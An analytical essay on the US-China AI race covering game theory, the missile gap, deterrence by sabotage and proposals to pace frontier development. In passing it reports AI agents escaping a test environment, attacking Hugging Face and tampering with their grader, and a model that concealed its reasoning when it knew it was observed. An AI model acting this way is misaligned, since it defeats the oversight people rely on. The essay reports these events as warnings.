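Leaders of Chinese AI companies sound more like their American counterparts. In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she said developers had begun to see a practical path to it. The AI safety writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu is aiming for a "fully self-training" model next. Tencent's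 chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

His impression is that these companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That difference matters for the argument about short leads, because a company might automate its research to make it cheaper and faster without expecting the result to overpower anyone. Luo and her peers accept something like the second premise, that AI will speed up the making of its successors, without thereby accepting the conclusion.

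In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further than the companies had and warned of a *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), an "intelligence explosion" or, more loosely, "intelligence burst". According to jacquesthibs, the article said that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

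The Party's journal presumably doesn't print such a warning against the leadership's wishes. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The article also treated an intelligence explosion as a danger to everyone, not as a prize. Chinese leaders who came to believe in very fast self-improvement could see it as either one, so the article doesn't prove that they will want to cooperate.

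On November 19, Trump met Xi at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, so most of what the public knows about the agreement comes from the American side. Neither American statement commits anyone to developing AI more slowly.

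Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They doubt that the United States has consistently raced either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and neither country keeps its AI work as secret as the early nuclear programs were. They worry that China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

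### How a belief can start a race

Political scientists call this kind of problem a security dilemma. One country takes steps to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both end up worse off. A simple game, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much the outcome depends on what the two countries believe.

Countries A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 4, because they spend more and take more risks without getting ahead. If only one races, it gains G at its rival's expense, so it gets 6 + G and the rival gets 6 − G. The table gives A's result first.

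| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 6 − G, 6 + G |
| **A races** | 6 + G, 6 − G | 4, 4 |

When B holds back, A does better by racing if G is above 0. When B races, A gets 4 by racing too and 6 − G by holding back, so it does better by racing only if G is above 2. B faces the same choice, which gives three cases:

- If G is below 0, both countries hold back.
- If G is between 0 and 2, each wants to race only if the other doesn't. One may go ahead while the other lets it. If neither knows what the other will do, each can race with probability G/2. With G at 1, both would then race a quarter of the time.
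- If G is above 2, both race whatever the other does. Each ends up with 4, although both could have had 6.

A country can act only on its estimate of G. If the true value is −1 but both governments think it is 5, they race, and each gets 4. They never discover their mistake, because neither sees what happens to a country that races alone.

Now suppose that the true value is 1, which B knows, while A thinks it is 5. A will race in any case, so B does better by holding back, for a payoff of 5, than by racing, for a payoff of 4. A gets 7 as long as B remains unconvinced. If A's speeches persuade B that the winner takes all, B will race too, and A's payoff will fall to 4. This looks a bit like the current situation, in which American officials talk about dominance while Chinese officials talk about deployment. American officials who describe AI as a race for dominance and warn of a Chinese rival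 therefore risk persuading China to race.

### The missile gap

Something similar happened in the Cold War, when the United States built up its missile forces partly to catch up with a Soviet lead that didn't exist. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. In August 1958, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

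American satellites started photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of deployed Soviet missiles to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four, and the missile gap was in America's favor.

The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles explains the start of the American build-up better than its final size. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but expanded the missile programs under political pressure, and Kennedy sped them up soon after he took office. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, long after its officials knew that the Soviet Union was not ahead. By then the armed forces, the manufacturers and many members of Congress had their own reasons to want them. The Soviet Union was in fact behind, which was probably one reason it sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. By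 about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

The highest estimates of Soviet strength had come from the US Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles. Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying by technology companies with past exaggerations of foreign threats by groups that had privileged information and something to gain. Altman's 2017 claim that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" fits this pattern well.

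Satellites settled the missile gap question in about a year because missiles are large enough for analysts to spot and count. A photograph can show how big a data center is, but not how capable the models inside it are. A mistaken belief about a rival's AI could therefore last much longer.

### The Manhattan Trap

A government may have good reason not to race to build superintelligence even if it is right that the winner would take all. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the beliefs of racing advocates that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

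If an American superintelligence would leave China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid Chinese interference only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win. But if China doesn't understand the stakes, the United States has no rival to race against. Hiding the project would be very hard because it would use enormous amounts of electricity and employ many well-known researchers. And if China expects to win, the race must be close, so the United States can't have the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time to work on safety.

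If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack.

A country that avoids war still has to control the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to defeat every army and every rival AI, which would leave its developers very little time to learn how to control it. If they failed, their own country would be as helpless against it as its enemies.

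Even if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage over China, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans. They could use it to carry out a coup, for example, and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back best in every case, but their text makes the meaning clear.)

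With these numbers, a country needs little trust in its rival to justify holding back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, from racing. Holding back is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If the payoff were only 3, a country would need to think its rival was more likely than not to hold back. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if countries only slightly prefer mutual restraint. That is true in that both could still agree to hold back, but the agreement would be much more fragile.

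They also give an example in which a government would choose to build superintelligence. The government estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it doesn't, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. A government that considers subjection to China as bad as human extinction will take the 10 percent risk. An agreement that lowered the 20 percent risk to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, if the government could tell whether China was complying.

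Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary uses of AI. But in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading countries and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognizable. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the trust that Katzke and Futerman rely on will be hard to create.

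The trap also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who thinks a lead would make the United States richer and its companies more successful for a few decades can support a fast program without contradiction, since China would hardly risk a nuclear war to prevent that. Katzke and Futerman accept this distinction, and in late 2024 they thought most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead of that kind. But a rival may not believe that those policymakers want only this, especially when prominent Americans talk about "global dominance" or an "eternal 1991".

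### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the fear of attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang then ran Scale AI. They say any country that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

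A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then blackmail or recruit an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers make the chips fail more often. If this didn't work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply. It would use missiles only later, if at all. The developer couldn't do much to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, that the whole project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that insiders and hackers could still get in.

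"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects the Manhattan Project for AGI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. It argues that China could watch such a project by satellite, that many of the best researchers for it would be Chinese citizens, and that China would act before the United States finished. To keep sabotage from leading to war, it recommends that governments state in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat, build large data centers far from cities, and let inspectors check that a data center runs only ordinary services.

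The historical evidence is mixed on whether states will attack a rival's program to keep it from gaining a decisive advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. Stuxnet did sabotage Iran's centrifuges, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Governments seem to consider preventive attacks on major powers much more often than they carry them out.

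Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have raised several objections to MAIM. They don't find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They doubt that spies could learn enough about a rival's progress to justify a war, especially since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each country would watch the other with growing suspicion, and a mistake could set off a war. And if one country reached superintelligence before the other attacked, it could presumably block the attack.

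Mazarr also worries about the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because Cold War deterrence relied on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM requires each side to be always ready to attack first. Mazarr would prefer that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs and make themselves less vulnerable.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary, which weakens the objection about hundreds of targets. A rival that is six months behind may not need to destroy anything if it can ruin a few training runs. But secret sabotage makes a poor deterrent, because it won't discourage a developer who blames the failed run on a bug. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that training often goes wrong by itself, since this gives an attacker cover, yet they also say that deterrence works only if everybody knows that each side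 is prepared to attack.

The lack of a clear threshold is the bigger problem. During an intelligence explosion, a government that judged its rival's progress by released models could be months behind. It would have to attack early, on poor evidence, or risk attacking too late. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so he doubts there will be a decisive moment. He may be right, but he also says perceptions will matter at least as much as reality.

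Wang now runs AI at Meta. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he warned that AI was approaching superintelligence and that what people did in the next year would have great consequences. The paper he co-wrote implies that a company that gets close to superintelligence, which could include Meta, should expect foreign governments to sabotage it.

### Losing, fighting and losing control

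Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose it, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI. People who want to race usually give too little attention to the risk of losing. At most one country can come first, and a country that provokes its rival into a serious effort makes its own victory less likely.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would attack to stop a rival. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over computers that seem to be doing no harm. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think clear signs of an intelligence explosion in the rival country could make leaders equally willing to take risks. A race would also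 make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many of the world's advanced chips come from there.

War could also come from misjudgment. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A government that was falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system that partly automated retaliation, is something of a precedent.

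When governments don't believe in superintelligence, they are less likely to start a preventive war, but they also take less care to avoid losing control of AI. Convincing leaders that superintelligence is near might therefore lead to better safety rules but also make rivals more nervous.

There is already some evidence that competition weakens safety work, though it comes from companies. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes that companies sometimes held models back for many months before release. By 2025, their reports usually described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. Brundage acknowledges that better procedures may explain part of this. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs.

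A race with many participants is more dangerous still, because the least careful one decides what happens to everybody. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging that a dangerous system is safe to build. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Rendall and colleagues see sharing AI safety findings as one form of cooperation that doesn't require much trust, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this kind of information could also show a rival that the country helping it isn't trying to destroy it.

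### Kreps's case for going faster

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks slow progress could be more dangerous than a race. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that countries get into wars mainly because they misjudge each other. She therefore sees the worst time as the period before AGI arrives, when countries know that something important is coming but not how far their rivals have got. Getting through this period faster would leave less time for a fatal mistake. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

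She also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. Before a government blockaded a port or imposed sanctions, for example, it could use AGI to work out how its rival would probably react. If rival governments used similar methods and got similar forecasts, they might be less likely to go to war by mistake. She imagines countries and companies building their own systems and agreeing on ways to test them, rather than sharing a single system under the United Nations.

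Kreps's case depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can see roughly how capable the leading models are, for instance from published tests and the amount of compute each developer uses. But a country that expects the winner to take all has a strong reason to hide its progress. Kreps acknowledges that a country might put itself at a disadvantage by being open with a secretive rival. The editors of the collection also ask whether competition makes openness less likely.

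The missile gap supports only half of her argument. Satellites ended that misunderstanding by letting Americans see what the Soviet Union had, which faster missile development wouldn't have done.

Kreps's argument also depends on her timeline. In 2025 she thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and decades of uncertainty would give governments many chances to make a terrible mistake. If AGI arrives by 2030, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and speeding up would save little time while leaving less time for safety work.

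### Whether a shared disaster would stop the race

Two formal models differ on whether rival countries would be careful if losing control of AI would ruin them both. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds that even an enormous disaster wouldn't delay anyone once a race is under way. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that shared dangers could lead to some cooperation.

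A simplified example makes Tan's surprising result easier to follow. Suppose that deploying AGI first is worth 10 to a developer, and that whoever deploys it has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that means a loss of 200 for every developer. A rival is about to deploy. If the developer deploys first, its expected payoff is 10 − 20, or −10. If it waits, its expected payoff is −20, because it faces the same danger without the prize. If the loss would be 1,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −90 and −100, so deploying first is still better by 10. Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

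This works only if waiting doesn't make a disaster less likely. Suppose the developer's waiting gave both sides time to cut the risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. If a disaster meant a loss of 200, waiting would be worth −8, which is better than −10. If it meant a loss of 1,000, waiting would be better by 50, so a larger disaster would give the developer a stronger reason to wait.

| | Tan | Root |
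|---|---|---|
| Players | Rival developers or countries | The United States and China |
| Choice | When to deploy AGI | At first, whether to cooperate or sabotage |
| Starting point | A race already under way | A single round that a country can begin by cooperating |
| Value of coming second | Close to zero | Less than under mutual cooperation if the rival sabotages |
| Effect of a shared disaster | Doesn't delay deployment | Could make cooperation possible |

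Root starts with two countries that each choose once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Cooperation would bring both the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. The outlook gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first. It improves only when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. The countries might then work together to stop dangerous AI from spreading, even if they kept competing in other ways.

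Tan compares his model with a 2025 model from RAND in which a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. He attributes the difference to where the models start. In the RAND model, the two sides can still choose whether to race, whereas in his the rival is already accelerating. He also predicts that smaller accidents wouldn't slow anyone down, because the prize would still be there. That seems too strong, since an accident could persuade developers that they couldn't control AGI, which would make the prize look smaller too.

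To discourage racing, he suggests either making whoever deploys liable for the whole cost of a disaster, including the other side's share, or having the winner promise to share the prize. Liability might work on companies, but no court could make the United States or China pay. Sharing might work on both companies and countries. In the earlier game, a gain of 3 makes both countries race. If each could credibly promise to share half of whatever it won, the gain would fall to 1.5, and neither would want to race against a rival that was already racing.

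Tan's starting point describes the leading AI companies better than it describes the two governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each be fairly sure the others will keep going. China's public statements suggest it hasn't yet decided to race for superintelligence, so the United States may still be able to influence that decision.

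## Whether a lead gives room to slow down

People who believe that a short lead could be decisive disagree about what to do with one. A country six months ahead could try to extend its lead, or spend some of those months making its AI safe before a rival catches up. Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, favors building a lead and then making good use of the time it gives. In late 2026 Amodei published two essays proposing that democracies spend part of their lead on safety. Whether his plan can work depends a good deal on how much time a lead actually gives.

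### The September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. An incident in July 2026 had also alarmed him. About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

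He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models. He argues that they could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to test models better, align them with human values, and study what happens inside them (interpretability).

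His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

American law makes the second step difficult. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a promise among competitors to slow down as an illegal agreement to restrict output. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver. He would prefer regulation because it also covers companies that don't want to cooperate.

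For the third step, Amodei describes several levels of agreement. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that they range from a ban on certain dangerous uses to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, with a broad slowdown the hardest to achieve. Amodei says any agreement must either be easy to verify or be so limited that a country couldn't gain a decisive military advantage by breaking it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects to his use of the SALT treaties as a model. Satellites could count the missiles those treaties limited, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

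Amodei accepts that China may not slow down. In a passage that Qian quotes, he argues that democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects will otherwise pull ahead. He thinks this would be very dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that China would take the safety risks American companies were trying to avoid and, if it came to no harm, could dominate democracies militarily with weapons such as AI-driven drones. To give democracies more room to slow down, Amodei wants stricter chip controls, better security at AI companies and measures against distillation. He expects these to widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

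### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a country has a lead of L months and runs at a fraction s of full speed, while its rival runs at full speed. It loses 1 − s months of its lead every month, so the lead lasts

L / (1 − s) months

If a country with a six-month lead slows to half speed while its rival continues at full speed, the lead lasts 12 months. The country makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains six months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 24 months, but the country makes 18 months' worth of progress and again gains six. A smaller slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total delay is never more than the original lead.

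This is a problem for Amodei, who wants an extra year or two. Researchers have measured a US lead over China of four to seven months, which is too short even if the United States used all of it. An extra year or two would require all of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to see by 2028. A government with a six-month lead that wanted to keep three months in reserve could run at half speed for only six months, which would gain it three months.

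A country can use each month of its lead only once, so timing matters too. If Amodei is right that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, a slowdown today may also achieve less than one next year, when researchers will have more dangerous models to study. But a government that keeps waiting for the best moment could wait too long, since nobody knows when models will become too dangerous to study safely.

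The formula also assumes that both countries have the same full speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If so, running at half speed would return the company to about its old pace. A Chinese rival that hadn't sped up wouldn't gain on it, but one that had sped up just as much would gain half a month every month.

The result changes more if the rival advances partly by copying, because a leader that slows down gives its rival less to copy. Suppose that the rival makes half a month's worth of progress each month through its own research and also closes a twelfth of the gap by copying. When the gap is six months, copying adds another half a month, so the rival exactly keeps pace with a leader at full speed. If the leader slows to a fraction s of full speed, then

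change in the lead per month = s − 0.5 − lead/12

The table shows how long a lead of six months would last.

| Leader's speed | Rival does all its own research at full speed | Rival starts out making half its progress by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 24 months | Shrinks toward three months and stays there |
| Half | 12 months | Never quite runs out; 2.2 months remain after a year |
| One-quarter | 8 months | About 13 months |
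| Full stop | 6 months | About 8 months |

These rates are assumptions, and a real rival might keep learning from models it had already obtained. But when a rival relies on copying, the leader loses less of its lead by slowing down than the simple formula implies. If the leader could also prevent the copying, the rival in this example would fall to half speed, and the leader could run at half speed indefinitely without losing any of its lead. Better security could therefore give the leader more time than the lead itself. But if the rival stole a finished model, the lead would disappear at once, however fast the leader was going.

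### The November essay

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make much of this compulsory for American companies. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

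The speed limit is the main new idea. After finishing a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile news roundup, reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

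The comparison is a good one, because the more AI adds to research, the more the wait slows a company down. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and has to wait three months before using it for research, so it is always one model behind. If each model makes research 20 percent faster than the last, the company runs at 1/1.2, or 83 percent, of full speed. By the simple formula, a six-month lead over a rival with no such rule would last three years. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would run at half speed and the lead would last one year. The wait would also guarantee the minimum generation time that Ord thinks likely anyway, so the rounds of self-improvement couldn't keep getting shorter.

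Amodei's second essay puts less emphasis on the limit set by China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei now says the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export controls. Neither position contradicts his September essay, but in September he presented the lead mainly as a limit on how far companies could slow down, and by November he was using it as a reason to believe they could slow down.

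Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial", because the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. It is unclear how much of the delay was a sacrifice, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it was postponing the training to protect the model from theft, and one critic accused Amodei of passing off a missed deadline as restraint. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

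Extra time is useful only if safety researchers can make progress in it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. OpenAI's experience gives some reason for doubt. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test its Astra model. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew someone was reading. They couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A few weeks were evidently not enough, though a year or two could still be useful. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, thinks that slowing down is inadequate.

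### The replies

Several of Amodei's competitors supported the September essay. Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier, but his only firm promise was that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow anyone down. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, saying that companies could police themselves without forming a cartel.

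Trump rejected the idea, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks replied that if Amodei really believed AI could end humanity, he had no business running an AI company. Trump assumes that someone will win and remain in control of what they have built, which Amodei questions. Even so, Amodei says the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended steps for the whole industry that are similar to the plan's embedded evaluators.

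Chinese officials and state media objected mostly to the part of Amodei's AI slowdown plan aimed at China. Beijing likened the plan to a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A commentary in the state newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". It also argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. *China Daily*, also state-run, compared the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also said that the United States and China should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call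 to put brakes on AI development*.

The chip controls in Amodei's plan are supposed to give the United States room to slow down, but these replies show that they also make China less willing to join the agreement that would let both countries slow down for longer. *The New Indian Express* cites a game-theory model in which a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper notes that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing. He could answer that China might refuse to cooperate even without the controls, in which case giving them up would only shorten the American lead.

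Some American critics worry more about who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply with the rules. If so, safety rules could help the current leaders turn a temporary lead over other American companies into a lasting one. An exemption for small developers might reduce the problem, as long as none of them could build a frontier model.

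### Spending compute instead of months

Parrack, in his October paper for Forethought, assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether the United States has room for it. He thinks it does, because America's real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research. His version of pacing slows only research, while companies and the government keep using AI. A government could do this by, for example, capping the compute that companies use for research.

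Parrack first considers the possibility that a company could slow down without losing progress, because rushing may lose more time than it saves. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has had to warn more than 100 organizations about what its agents did. If such setbacks stop a company's work for two months a year, it would make as much progress by working steadily at five-sixths of full speed. But he has no evidence that a slower company would avoid the setbacks, and several came from poor security that a company could fix at any speed.

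Parrack also argues that slower progress would give companies time to protect their models from spies. The copying example supports him, since preventing copying helped the leader more than anything else did.

His argument rests mainly on the estimate that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, and equally good AI, can do research about 1.9 times as fast. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, doubling the compute would, by the same relationship, make research about 1.4 times as fast.

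On these figures, the American company could match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its compute. It would then run at 53 percent of its full speed, and its lead would never run out. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company does. That would take 57 percent of the American company's compute and make its research 1.4 times as fast as its rival's, so its lead would grow while it used the other 43 percent for safety and security.

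If American companies had been 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones for the past few years, their lead should have grown by about 11 months a year, but it hasn't grown nearly that fast. Perhaps Chinese companies made up most of the difference by copying, in which case the United States can't count on the extra speed until its companies are more secure. Or perhaps compute matters less than Parrack thinks. He expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research, though, so the past may not be a good guide.

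He also points out that compute can run AI as well as improve it. With nine times as much compute as China, the United States could have nine times as many AI workers even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China had one unit of compute and spent half of it on research, and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. This advantage doesn't depend on a lead in research, so pacing wouldn't reduce it. But it would be less useful in a war if, as Amodei fears, China could do more with each AI worker because it has more factories.

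One of the three objections Parrack considers to his argument is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. This objection seems serious. By his figures, if China's leading company has less than 29 percent of the country's AI compute, a project that pooled all of China's compute would have more than the leading American company. The United States could easily match such a project by combining several companies' chips, but the companies would probably need an antitrust exemption or a government order.

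Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. If the leading company's advantage in compute fell from 3.5-fold to twofold, it would have to run at 70 percent of full speed, rather than 53 percent, to keep its lead. The fall would probably be gradual, because China would have to buy and install the chips. A government that tracked shipments could speed up again, though smuggling and rented chips would make the change harder to detect.

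The United States might also fall behind by accident, since outsiders can't see a rival's best models. If it were three months behind and could still do research 1.9 times as fast, it would catch up in a little over three months. Someone who expects a modest or durable advantage could accept this. But someone who thinks a lead of a few months could bring permanent domination would think the United States has to avoid those three months in second place, and would take little comfort in its larger supply of chips. Parrack's case is therefore most persuasive to people who already doubt that short leads are decisive.

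### How large a lead would be enough

Qian doubts that any lead will seem large enough to justify slowing down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States needed to get further ahead before it could be comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", a goal that sets no point at which a government could start to slow down.

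She blames the "but China" bundle, her term for six claims about Chinese strengths that people use to argue against US regulation. The claims concern talent, electricity, data, commercial success, open models and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks people who make them often mistake an ambition for an achievement or a resource for a usable ability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. People also say China has more data, but only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and the big Chinese platforms don't share theirs. She thinks these strengths matter little for pacing because none of them could turn into a frontier model during a short slowdown.

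Sacks provides some evidence for her view, since his advice to hurry stayed the same even as his estimate of the American lead grew. But Qian makes the anxiety sound more irrational than it is. If power depends on how widely a country uses AI, people have reason to worry about factories as well as frontier models. Schneider, Lambert and Sun also point out in *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier properly. A government that is unsure how far ahead it is will want to keep some of its lead in reserve, but it could decide in advance how much. A rule such as "slow down while at least three independent measures put us six months ahead" would stop officials from repeatedly raising the lead they require out of fear.

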